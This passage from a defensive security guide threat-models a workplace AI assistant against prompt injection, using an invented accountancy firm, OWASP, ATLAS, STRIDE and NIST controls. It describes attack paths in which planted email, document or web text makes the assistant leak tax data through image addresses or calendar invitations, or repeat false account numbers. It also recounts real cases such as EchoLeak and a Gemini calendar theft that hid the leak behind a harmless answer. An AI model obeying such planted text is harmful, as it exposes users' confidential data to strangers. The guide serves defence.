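This one email involves five of OWASP's ten application risks. A team that filed it only under Prompt Injection might look for a better classifier and overlook the image. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Invicti, a vendor of security testing software, points out that Improper Output Handling now covers interfaces that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in an answer. That automatic fetch is the step Microsoft fixed in EchoLeak. The entry also fell from fifth place to tenth, so a team that worked through the list in order would reach this fix last, although it may be the easiest to make.

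OWASP's description of Sensitive Information Disclosure also helps teams find outbound channels. According to Respan, OWASP counts tool-call arguments, logs and response times, as well as the answer itself, among the ways data can leak. By that standard, the detailed logs suggested by the NCSC need the same protection as the mailbox.

The list for agents describes the middle of the attack better than its beginning and end. TechRepublic summarises Agent Goal Hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. That description fits a planted request to open the price list, but it fits less well when the attacker changes only a detail, as in the example of Anna's false address, where the assistant carries out the task the employee gave it. A threat model should describe that attack separately, because a monitor that looks for unexpected actions would not detect it.

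Unlike OWASP's lists, ATLAS preserves the order of events. A team can see from the sequence that blocking the image prevents this theft even if every earlier step succeeds, and can turn each step into a test. But ATLAS does not show how likely the sequence is in a particular product or how much the price list is worth. It may also lag behind new features, because its entries come from attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated. Before ReLeak, few teams would have found Copilot's background processing of saved files in any catalogue.

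None of the schemes records that the employee had legitimate access to the price list but the stranger should never have benefited from it. Identity and Privilege Abuse comes closest, but a team still has to write its own rule, for example that text from outside the company may not cause the assistant to open an internal file.

### What a threat model can take from each document

The documents are of different types, which limits what each can contribute. A taxonomy such as NIST's sorts attacks into classes, whether they are common or rare. A ranked list contains the risks its compilers consider most pressing. A catalogue of techniques records how attackers have carried out each step of an attack, and a set of requirements lists what must be in place.

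OWASP publishes both a ranked list of ten threats to agents and a taxonomy of 17 threat types, according to Fidelis Security, a vendor that recommends the list for quick use and the taxonomy for depth. A team that used only the list could not tell whether an omitted threat was irrelevant to its assistant or merely ranked lower across the industry.

| Document | Kind | What it can supply | What the team has to add |
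|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Taxonomy | Consistent terms for attackers' goals and capabilities | Who can write to each source the assistant reads |
| OWASP's top tens | Ranked lists | A check for missing risks, and common remedies | Its own priorities, based on its data and tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of techniques | Steps in an attack route, and cases to turn into tests | Routes through its own product that nobody has published |
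| ETSI's baseline | Requirements | Duties that developers and operators have to meet | Evidence that each one is met |
| The NCSC's post | Advice | A reason to assume that some attacks will succeed | The limit of acceptable risk, and who accepts it |

These documents help most with the second and third of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's four questions, which ask what can go wrong and what to do about it. To answer the first, what the team is working on, the team needs to describe its actual installation, including its data, settings and connected tools. It also needs to test that installation to answer the fourth, whether the work was good enough.

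Teams that have to satisfy several frameworks can save time with a published mapping. The 2026 application list has an appendix that relates its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and states which version of each it used. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. A mapping shows only that two documents address the same subject, so an auditor will need other evidence that an organisation has a control and that the control would stop the hostile email.

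Every reference should include the edition. OWASP's label LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list, but in the 2026 list it means Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway use and cost. A reader who sees "LLM06: passed" in an old test report could think the supplier had tested spending limits, when it had tested what the assistant was allowed to do.

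## A threat model written out for one workplace assistant

This section uses an invented accountancy firm to show how a team might describe its own installation. The firm has 600 people and prepares accounts and tax returns for small companies. It has bought a hosted assistant that reads each employee's mail, shared files and web pages. The assistant also drafts replies, creates calendar invitations and displays images in its answers. The firm's settings and test results are invented too, but researchers or criminals have attacked real products in ways much like the three attack paths described here.

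### What the firm protects and what it leaves out

The firm's list of assets begins with its clients' tax files, which contain income figures, bank details and identity numbers. It also includes employees' mail and calendars, the log of the assistant's prompts, and the accuracy of any answer that an employee might pass on to a client. Microsoft advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. The firm sets three limits:

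- The assistant never sends client data outside the firm unless an employee has seen the data and the recipient.
- Text from one client never causes the assistant to open another client's file.
- Nobody pays money into an account that only the assistant has supplied.

A threat model must also state what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues excluded malicious users, compromised computers and a dishonest model provider from the threat model for AgentSentry. The firm makes similar exclusions, because its existing threat model covers dishonest employees and stolen passwords, and its contract covers the vendor's conduct. Readers can then see, for example, that a successful test of image loading gives no assurance about an employee who copies files on purpose.

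### The data-flow diagram in words

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of element in a data-flow diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The firm's external entities are the employee and everyone else who can write something the assistant reads. Its processes are the model, the tools, the chat window and the software that assembles the prompt. Its data stores are the mailboxes, shared files, calendars and prompt log.

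The table lists the flows in roughly the order they happen and names the trust boundary that each one crosses.

| Flow | Trust boundary |
|---|---|
| A client, supplier or stranger emails an employee | Entry |
| A client saves a document in a folder it shares with the firm | Entry |
| The vendor's search service supplies a stored copy of a web page | Entry |
| The employee types a question | None |
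| Emails, files, calendar entries and web pages join the question in one prompt | Prompt |
| The prompt goes to the vendor's model, which returns an answer or a tool call | Vendor, covered by contract |
| Software runs the tool call, such as a file search or a new invitation | Action |
| The chat window shows the answer to the employee | Action |
| The employee's browser requests an image from the address in the answer | Exit |
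| The calendar system emails an invitation to its guests | Exit |
| The employee sends a reply that the assistant drafted | Exit |
| The software saves prompts, answers and tool calls in the log | None, but the log needs the same protection as the mail |

The prompt boundary is the easiest to miss, because the mailbox and the assistant are both behind the firm's login page. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare assistant, defines eight trust boundaries and assumes that flows within each are secure. If the accountancy firm made the same assumption and drew a single boundary around the mailbox and the assistant, it would treat a stranger's email as safe as soon as it arrived.

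The diagram also shows an inconsistency in the product. An employee has to send each reply, but the calendar system sends invitations without anyone's approval. An invitation is an email with a date attached, so the assistant can in effect send email on its own.

### Where STRIDE fits badly

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended it to all of Microsoft's product teams. For each element of the diagram, a team asks whether any of the six could happen there. The definitions below follow Microsoft's, and the last column applies them to a hostile email that makes the assistant leak a tax file.

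| Category | Meaning | Fit with the hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's login details | Poor: the attacker writes from a real address and never logs in |
| Tampering | Maliciously changing data | Partial: the attacker adds an email, as anyone may, and changes no record |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Unusual: the log names the employee, who can truthfully deny asking for the file |
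| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | Good for the result, but it does not describe the route |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | None in this attack |
| Elevation of privilege | An unprivileged user gaining privileged access | Partial: the attacker benefits from the employee's access without ever holding it |

Spoofing and elevation of privilege fit this case poorly because both involve someone gaining access they should not have. Here the assistant has valid credentials, the employee's access is legitimate, and the assistant is allowed to use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A team that follows the definitions strictly might record only information disclosure and then look for a fault in the file permissions, which are correct.

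Specialists have not agreed on how STRIDE should cover prompt injection. Sophos, a security vendor, lists it under both spoofing and tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but redefines some, so that elevation of privilege means jailbreaking. That definition still leaves out the hostile email, because its instructions may not involve anything the model's developer prohibits. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe tool calls.

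Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods designed for AI systems on a real product, a small company's software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They compared the threats each method found with OWASP's list for language-model applications. The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, though the other two found it. None found improper output handling, excessive agency or misinformation. For the accountancy firm, these would be the image address in Path 1, the invitation in Path 2 and the false answer in Path 3. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP entry, but a firm that relied on any one of these methods could plausibly miss the same threats.

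In *PHANTOM-B*, Adam Shostack (2026), who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole and proposes a second checklist for the parts that use a language model. Its eight threats include prompt injection and over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output because checking it takes time and effort. He intends the list to start discussion and warns that a specific threat may not fit under any heading. It is sensible to use STRIDE the same way, since the firm gains little from deciding whether the hostile email counts as tampering.

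The firm therefore starts the discussion with both lists. Wherever a flow crosses the action or exit boundary, the firm adds its own question, which is whose text could have caused the flow and whether the firm would have agreed if that person had asked directly. The firm would refuse a stranger who asked for a client's tax file, so the assistant must not send the file because a stranger's text told it to.

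### The same row for every path

Each path gets a row with nine fields, listed vertically below for readability. Most fields are self-explanatory, but two need more care.

"If the model obeys" assumes that the attacker's text has got past every filter and the model has followed it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends asking what-if questions like this one, in which some or all of the controls fail. The answer shows whether anything other than the model would prevent the harm.

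"Test evidence" separates the actions the model attempted from those that took effect. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action takes effect, but they also record whether an undefended agent proposes it. The firm needs both numbers because the proposed actions show how well the model and its filters resist attacks, and the completed actions show whether the controls behind them work.

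### Path 1: from an outside email to an image address

A stranger sends a tax manager a long email about routine matters with a request planted in it. The manager later asks the assistant what is outstanding that week, and the assistant retrieves the email. Following the planted request, the assistant opens a client's tax file and puts some of its contents into the address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

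| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who can write the source | Anyone who can email the employee |
| Data reachable | Everything the employee can open, which for a tax manager includes about 200 clients' tax files |
| Exit or effect | An image address, which the browser requests automatically |
| User action needed | An ordinary question that leads the assistant to retrieve the email |
| Controls | The vendor's injection filter; images load only from the firm's own account on its file store; managers can open only their own clients' files |
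| If the model obeys | It writes an image address containing tax data, the browser refuses to request it, and the employee sees a broken image |
| Test evidence | 16 November 2026: the model wrote such an address in 9 of 300 trials, and no request reached the test server. A tester then requested outside images in 40 different forms: none loaded with the restriction on, and all 40 loaded with it off |
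| Residual risk | A fault in the chat window or file store could let a request out, and one address can hold a name, an identity number and bank details |
| Owner | The partner in charge of tax |

The 300 trials give more evidence about the filter than about the image restriction, which was tested only the nine times the model wrote a harmful address. The tester therefore also requested images directly, without relying on planted text. Trying different forms of request reveals more about a fixed software rule than repeating the same one. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.

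Before these tests, the vendor's default setting had also allowed images from several of its own services. The firm listed its outbound channels, found that one of these services would fetch an outside address on request, and removed all of those services from the allowlist.

*Silent Egress* (2026) explains why the firm checks the outgoing request as well as the incoming email. In a traditional attack of this type, the attacker has to specify the request a server will make. With a language model, the attacker can describe the desired result in ordinary language and let the model construct the request. A filter that searches incoming mail for a web address carrying data won't find one, because the model adds the data later.

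*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) assesses attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar events and shared documents, and rates them all "very likely". The attacker needs roughly a graduate's skills, a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. The rating is based on how easy an attempt is, so the firm still has to estimate how many attempts criminals will make and state its assumptions.

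A refused image request is also a useful warning, because it may mean that the model has just followed an outsider's instructions. The firm sends each refused request to its security team, along with the prompt that led to it. An employee who sees a broken image is unlikely to report it, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suggests judging a programme partly by whether misuse shows up in logs before users report it.

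### Path 2: from a client's document to an outside invitation

A client shares a folder with the firm, and someone plants a request in one of its documents. It reads like a note about arranging the year-end meeting, but it leads the assistant to add an outside guest and put confidential figures in the invitation's description. When an employee asks the assistant to set up the meeting described in the document, the calendar system emails the invitation to the guest, who reads the figures.

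Miggo, a security vendor, demonstrated a similar way to get data out of Google's Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo planted instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new event that the attacker could read, summarised the victim's private meetings in its description, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. The accountancy firm uses a different product, so Google's fix does not protect it.

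| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who can write the source | Anyone who can edit the client's folder, including the client's staff and other advisers, and anyone who has taken over one of their accounts |
| Data reachable | That client's folder, including the firm's own working notes; before the change described below, everything the employee could open |
| Exit or effect | An invitation emailed to a guest outside the firm |
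| User action needed | Asking for a meeting, then approving the invitation |
| Controls | The assistant works in one client's folder at a time; invitations to outsiders wait for approval; the assistant cannot write a description and has to choose the title from a fixed list |
| If the model obeys | It adds the attacker as a guest, and the invitation waits. If the employee approves it, the attacker learns the time and receives the link to the video call |
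| Test evidence | 18 November 2026, old settings: test data reached an outside mailbox in 14 of 50 trials. 25 November, new settings: no invitation left without approval in 50 trials, and every description was blank. Nobody has yet tested whether employees notice a wrong guest |
| Residual risk | An employee may approve the wrong guest, who could then join a confidential call |
| Owner | The partner in charge of client services |

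The firm changed its settings because of the test on 18 November. Until then, its records had said that the assistant could not send anything without an employee's approval. The assistant did need approval to send replies, but it could send invitations without it.

The firm first considered allowing invitations only to clients' known addresses. That would have stopped an unknown guest but not an attacker who controlled a client's approved mailbox. It could also have let one client receive another client's figures. Confining the assistant to one folder prevents this, because the other client's data never enters the prompt. The restriction also follows ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. An employee who wants to compare two clients has to do so without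 the assistant.

The approval screen shows each guest's full address and marks anyone who has not previously met the client's team. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires technical measures to support that oversight, and a button labelled "Send invitation?" would probably not be enough. Even with a good screen, some employees will approve without reading. The blank description limits what they can disclose by mistake, and the host of a video call can still refuse to admit a stranger.

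### Path 3: from a web page to a false answer

An employee asks the assistant which account a client should pay its tax into. The assistant finds a web page with an attacker's account number and repeats the number in its answer. The assistant sends nothing outside the firm, but the employee forwards the answer to the client, who pays the attacker.

This problem has already affected ordinary web users. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that people lost money after calling fraudulent support numbers in Google's AI-written search summaries. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details, but Gizmodo describes similar findings by the security vendor Aurascape in both Google's summaries and the search assistant Perplexity. For *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Germain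 got both systems to repeat his invented claim that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists.

A page can cause this harm without containing any instruction. It may state a false number, which the model repeats as it would a true one. A filter that looks for planted commands will not catch such a page, so the firm needs controls that check the answer or limit its sources.

| Field | Entry |
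|---|---|
| Who can write the source | Anyone who can publish a page that the search service returns, or post on an existing one |
| Data reachable | None needed, though client details in the prompt could make a false answer more convincing |
| Exit or effect | A false account number, phone number, deadline or tax rule in the answer |
| User action needed | Asking the question, then acting on the answer or passing it on |
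| Controls | Software shows account numbers, phone numbers and deadlines from a list the firm maintains; web search on tax questions covers only official sites; a second employee confirms new payment details by phoning a number already on file |
| If the model obeys | The employee sees a false statement, and none of the controls on outgoing data has any effect |
| Test evidence | 23 November 2026, in a trial workspace: 17 of 60 answers repeated a planted error when search covered all test pages, and none of 60 did when it covered only official sites. When the employee pasted in the page's address, 11 of 20 did |
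| Residual risk | The employee may rely on a false statement about something the list does not cover |
| Owner | The partner responsible for technical standards |

Common security tests provide no evidence for this row. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent takes an unauthorised action, such as sending a message or changing a record. An assistant could therefore give a false account number every time and still have an attack success rate of zero. To test for false answers, the firm has to compare the assistant's answers with facts it already knows.

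The result for pasted addresses shows a gap in the restriction to official sites, since an employee can still direct the assistant to any page by pasting its address. The firm could block pasted addresses, but employees often need summaries of clients' websites, so it keeps the feature and relies on the maintained list and the phone check for payments, where an error would cost the most.

These controls also catch accidental mistakes. A model may invent a deadline or repeat last year's, and an employee who trusts it will make the same error as one misled by an attacker. The firm can correct the answer without knowing whether the mistake was accidental or planted. Microsoft's threat modelling guidance for AI systems also includes accidental failures.

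### A vague entry and a testable one

Before this exercise, the firm's risk register had one line on prompt injection: "Prompt injection, mitigated by filter." According to Microsoft's general guidance on threat modelling, a well-written threat includes the attacker, any preconditions, what the attacker does, and the consequences for assets and users. The table compares the old line with Path 1 on these four points, then adds the control and its test.

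| Point | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not stated | Anyone who can email an employee |
| Preconditions | Not stated | The assistant retrieves the email while answering a question |
| What the attacker does | "Prompt injection" | Plants a request that leads the assistant to copy tax data into an image address |
| Consequences | Not stated | A stranger reads a client's tax data |
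| Control | "Mitigated by filter" | Images load only from the firm's own account on its file store |
| Test | Not stated | No image request, in any form the chat window can display, reaches an outside test server |

Nobody could disprove the old entry's claim that the filter mitigated the risk, because the filter did stop some attacks and the claim would have been true whether it stopped half of them or nearly all. A single image arriving at the test server would disprove the new entry. The old entry also made Paths 2 and 3 easy to miss, because a reader would assume that the filter dealt with invitations and false answers too.

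A testable entry still needs someone to run the test. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study, seven people on the development team reviewed the results and asked for templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing work tickets to make threat modelling practical for them. The accountancy firm therefore gives each test a ticket with a due date. The IT manager runs the tests, but the partner named in the row decides whether to accept the residual risk. That partner answers to the clients whose data is at stake and can turn a feature off if the risk is too high.

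### Changes that require a revision

The firm revises the threat model when a change affects who can write to the assistant's sources, what data the assistant can reach, or where its output can go. ETSI requires organisations to address the risks of a new or changed setting, but a vendor can also change a hosted assistant without the customer doing anything, so the firm watches for the vendor's changes as well as its own.

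| Change | Example at the firm | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | The assistant gains access to clients' bookkeeping software | Who can write each field there, such as an invoice description, and what data all three paths can now reach |
| New tool | The assistant can run code or send replies itself | Every exit, with a new row for each one that the existing paths do not cover |
| New model | The vendor replaces the model behind the assistant | All tests that depend on the model's behaviour, plus a short check of the fixed restrictions |
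| New permission | Someone opens a folder of tax files to the whole firm | Data reachable in Path 1, and the size of the possible loss |
| New image source or search site | The vendor adds a domain to its default list | Whether the domain forwards requests, or lets outsiders publish there |
| Memory between conversations | The assistant begins to remember facts about suppliers | How long planted text can last, and who can delete it |
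| Failed test or published attack | Researchers report a new way to get data out of a similar product | The matching exit in every row |

A new permission can change the risk even if the attacker, the email and the model stay the same. As Natanzi and Tang point out, text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Memory would change Path 3 in particular. An employee might click a summary button in March that plants a hidden prompt in the assistant's memory, like the buttons Microsoft (2026) found, and get a biased recommendation in June. Nothing in the June conversation would show the cause. The firm would have to add stored memories to the diagram as a new data store, with a prompt boundary between them and the employee's question.

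When the model changes, ETSI requires organisations to rerun their evaluations on the released version they intend to use. It only recommends that vendors help customers prepare, for example with preview access, so the firm asks for advance notice in its contract. The firm also repeats its tests every month in case the vendor changes something without announcing it.

Most changes affect only part of the document. Suppose the vendor announces that the assistant can now send replies without an employee's approval. The firm removes the approval step from the existing reply flow in the diagram. It then adds a fourth row, from an outside email to an automatic reply, and works through the same nine fields. The assistant can reach the same data as in Path 1, but a reply can carry far more of it than an image address can, and the recipient may be the attacker who wrote the original email. The firm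 leaves automatic replies switched off until the row has a control, a test result and a partner willing to accept the residual risk.

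## How the threat model changes US security plans and audit reports

The accountancy firm wrote its threat model for its own use, but many organisations also have to describe their safeguards to outsiders. US federal agencies, and companies that run systems for them, keep a system security plan. Commercial customers more often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. A sentence in any of these documents can be accurate even while an assistant is sending data out because of instructions in a planted email.

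### How a system security plan works

The system's owner first draws a boundary around the servers, software and data that the plan covers, and lists the connections that cross it. The owner then rates the harm a breach could do as low, moderate or high. That rating determines a starting set of security and privacy controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Each control has a code whose letters stand for its family, such as AC-6 in the access control family.

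The owner writes a statement of how the system meets each control. An assessor checks the statements by reading records, interviewing staff and testing the system. The plan of action and milestones lists each weakness, the date for its repair and the person responsible. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate.

The threat model changes the security plan mainly through the blanks that many controls leave for the organisation to fill in. AC-4 requires a system to enforce the organisation's rules on where information may flow, and SI-10 requires checks on the inputs the organisation lists. If nobody lists incoming email as an input to the assistant, the system can pass SI-10 without anyone checking how the assistant handles email.

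Most of a hosted assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so the customer's plan inherits many statements from the vendor. Before ReLeak, a customer could have inherited Microsoft's statement that Copilot's code interpreter had no network access, and the plan would have been wrong. The customer should test inherited statements before relying on them, where the product allows it.

### Five controls that can pass while the attack succeeds

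Reddy and Gujral match six steps of EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, to nine SP 800-53 controls. The table below lists five of those controls and adds an illustrative compliance statement for each.

| Control | Step in EchoLeak | A usual statement | Why it can stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | The planted email arrives | "The system checks form fields and scans attachments for malware." | The email is ordinary text with no attachment |
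| AC-6, least privilege | Copilot retrieves the email | "Staff can open only what their work requires, and the assistant has the same access." | The employee is entitled to read both the email and the confidential file |
| AC-4, information flow | Copilot puts data into a link or image address | "Data loss rules stop staff from emailing confidential files to outsiders." | Nobody emails a file |
| SC-7, boundary protection | The browser contacts Teams, which contacts the attacker's server | "Browsers load images only from approved domains." | Teams is an approved domain |
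| AU-3, audit record content | Copilot leaves the email out of its citations | "Each record shows the user, time, file and result." | The record correctly shows that the employee's account opened the file |

All five statements could be true on the day of the theft. Although confidential data reached an outsider, whether AC-4 failed depends on the rule in the blank. The attack did not break a rule against emailing confidential files, but it did break a rule that no confidential data may reach an outside server by any route, and a test could have shown this before the attack.

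The mapping for AC-6 is debatable. Reddy and Gujral say the retrieval itself breached least privilege, because Copilot brought a stranger's email into the same context as internal files. But an assistant that summarises email has to read email, so many assessors would probably find no excess access. AC-4 seems to fit better, because the problem lies in combining the two sources. The organisation could adopt the rule Reddy and Gujral recommend, that the assistant answers from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones.

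The mapping for AU-3 also needs care, because a citation shows the user where an answer came from, while an audit record is for administrators and investigators. Copilot could omit the citation while a log still recorded the email. An assessor therefore has to check whether the log lists the text that went into each prompt.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against parts of the attack. They expect a strict browser policy to stop the automatic leak, but don't expect labels around outside text to stop it. A security plan can't cite these ratings as evidence. One passage refers to "our tests", but they acknowledge elsewhere that they ran no experiments, and the table's caption describes the ratings as theoretical. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to test.

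### Three statements rewritten for the accountancy firm

Suppose a federal contract requires the invented accountancy firm to keep a system security plan that covers its assistant. In Path 1 of the firm's threat model, an outside email causes the assistant to copy client tax data into an image address. The new statements below use the settings and test results from that path, plus some invented details about the logs.

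| Control | Before | After | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10 | "The vendor's filter blocks malicious prompts." | "Anyone can email text that the assistant may read. The vendor's filter stops some planted requests and misses others. The firm relies on SC-7 to keep tax data from leaving in an image address." | The planted emails and results from 16 November 2026, when the model wrote a harmful image address in 9 of 300 trials, and the product version tested |
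| SC-7 | "A firewall and a list of approved domains control outbound traffic." | "The chat window loads images only from the firm's own account on its file store. It refuses all other image addresses, including those of the vendor's other services." | The current setting, and the test server's log for 40 forms of image request: none arrived with the restriction on, and all 40 did with it off |
| AU-3 | "The system logs all user activity." | "For each answer, the assistant's log records the question, every email, file and web page in the prompt, the author of each where known, and every tool call. The file store's own log names only the employee." | Logs for one of the nine harmful answers, which the assessor uses to trace the refused image request back to the planted email |

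An assessor could have confirmed the old SI-10 statement by sending one crude injection and checking that the filter blocked it. The new statement discloses that the filter misses some attacks and identifies the control that has to work when it does. The official who accepts the risk needs this information to decide, and the assessor needs it to know which control to examine, even though the new statement may look worse than the old one.

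The assessor can repeat the SC-7 test in a few minutes, including the run with the restriction off.

For AU-3, the assessor should trace the refused request back to the email without help from the tester who planted it. If the assessor has to guess, the log is missing something that the firm would need after a real attack.

The two remaining weaknesses need different treatment. The file store's log doesn't show whether the assistant or the employee took an action. The firm may be able to fix this once its suppliers support separate identities, so it belongs on the plan of action, with a date for the next review. The filter's misses have no realistic repair date, because no vendor can say when models will stop following planted requests. If the firm put them on the plan of action too, it would probably postpone the deadline every year. It is better to record them as a residual risk, with the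 next test date and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

The firm had to work out for itself how general controls apply to an assistant. NIST is preparing overlays to help with this, each adapting the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance for a particular application, and set values for the blanks. An overlay for assistants could, for example, name retrieved emails and web pages as inputs under SI-10.

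NIST called the project COSAiS, for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", until 20 October 2026. It then renamed it COSIS, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with the September executive order. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases:

| Use case | Documents on the project page in October 2026 |
|---|---|
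| Generative systems, including assistants | Concept paper only |
| Predictive systems | Concept paper and annotated outline |
| Single agents | Concept paper only |
| Several agents working together | Concept paper only |
| Controls for developers | Concept paper only |

The concept paper dates from August 2025. The outline, from January 2026, is a discussion draft that precedes the first public draft, and it covers predictive systems such as software that reviews job applications or assesses credit. An organisation writing a plan for an assistant in December 2026 therefore has no NIST overlay to follow for Path 1.

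The accountancy firm's product would also fall under two of the use cases, since it answers questions as an assistant and creates invitations as an agent. Until NIST publishes those overlays, the firm can apply the same method itself by filling in each relevant blank, giving the attack path as its reason, and noting that it will compare its wording with NIST's when a draft appears.

### Separating the assistant's actions from the employee's

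An assistant often contacts other systems with the employee's own access token, which proves that the holder may use an account, so those systems record the employee as the person who acted. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a blog post by the small firm Darinor, gives the example of a planted instruction that makes an agent export a customer list at 2 a.m. under an employee's name. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers against this arrangement in its documentation and recommends separate identities, so that audit logs show whether an agent or a human took each action.

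In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* similarly advised giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. Agents that instead run with a user's authority undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something.

This has been technically possible since January 2020. OAuth, the standard many services use to grant access, has an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693). It lets one token identify both the person who delegated a task (in the `sub` field) and the software doing it (in the `act` field). If the accountancy firm's file store supported this, its log could show that the assistant opened a tax file on behalf of the tax manager. In Darinor's view, most agent software still acts under the user's name alone.

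Logging two names would help the firm's investigators tell which files the assistant opened and which the manager opened. But the entry would have the same two names whether the manager or a stranger's email had prompted the request, so the firm still needs the prompt record in the rewritten AU-3 statement.

A proposed NIST project may cover both kinds of record. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) propose demonstrating how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Their areas of interest include linking an agent's actions to its own identity and tracking where prompts and input data came from, so that software can take the source into account before allowing an action. They ask the public which controls prevent prompt injection or limit its impact, but do not recommend any.

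Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers, from the project's scope. Reddy and Gujral describe Copilot as such a system, so an EchoLeak-style attack on an assistant that only answers questions may fall outside the project. The accountancy firm's assistant also creates invitations, so it is probably within scope.

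Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, and in October it published a further post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The wider standards work is also unfinished. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

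An approval in the log may not mean that the employee considered the request. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack on logins in which criminals send so many prompts to a victim's phone that the victim eventually accepts one. For Path 2, where an employee approves an invitation, the firm should therefore record what the approval screen displayed as well as the click.

### How FedRAMP treats AI assistants

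FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. A service had to meet five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- separation and protection of customer data
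- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- availability through a federal purchasing scheme
- the ability to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's faster process, called 20x, within two months

None of the criteria mentions prompt injection. But they determined which services went first, not everything an assessor would examine, so the omission doesn't show that certification leaves out prompt injection.

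FedRAMP formally launched 20x in June 2026, after a pilot. It replaces much of the narrative about a product's security with measurements called Key Security Indicators. The rewritten SC-7 statement would suit this approach because it includes a result that anyone can repeat. A poorly chosen measurement can still mislead, as a narrative can. During EchoLeak, for example, the share of image requests going to approved domains could have been 100% even as data leaked.

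Certifications come in classes. Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, describes Class B as suitable for light or small-scale use, and Class C as covering common business services that a whole agency might use. In November 2026, Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported these positions:

| Service | Status |
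|---|---|
| Perplexity's enterprise product and API | Full Class C certification, the first |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Class C certification from the pilot |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Class B certification from the pilot |
| Anthropic products | In the certification process |

Since 21 October, FedRAMP has marked pilot certifications in its public listing so that buyers can distinguish them from full ones.

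Perplexity says its certification brings live web search into a certified environment. That environment may be well protected, but live search brings in pages that strangers wrote. An agency's threat model should place a trust boundary where those pages enter, even though the search service is inside the certified product.

Agencies will deal with two kinds of paperwork for a while. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the closing date for applications under the older route, Rev5. In *Time for a Change*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 authorisations to end by the end of 2028.

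A certification also leaves each agency to make its own judgement about risk when it grants an authorisation to operate, according to *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, a guide by the compliance firm A-LIGN. But under the May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), agencies must not add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate determines that they are needed. An agency that wanted to make an injection test a condition of use would probably need such a determination, and a written attack path would help justify it. The agency can test its own settings and connected data without imposing anything on the supplier.

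### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates tell a buyer

Outside government, a supplier often answers a question about prompt injection by sending its audit documents. These can be good evidence that the company manages access, staff and software changes carefully, but the supplier's own choices determine whether they include anything about injection.

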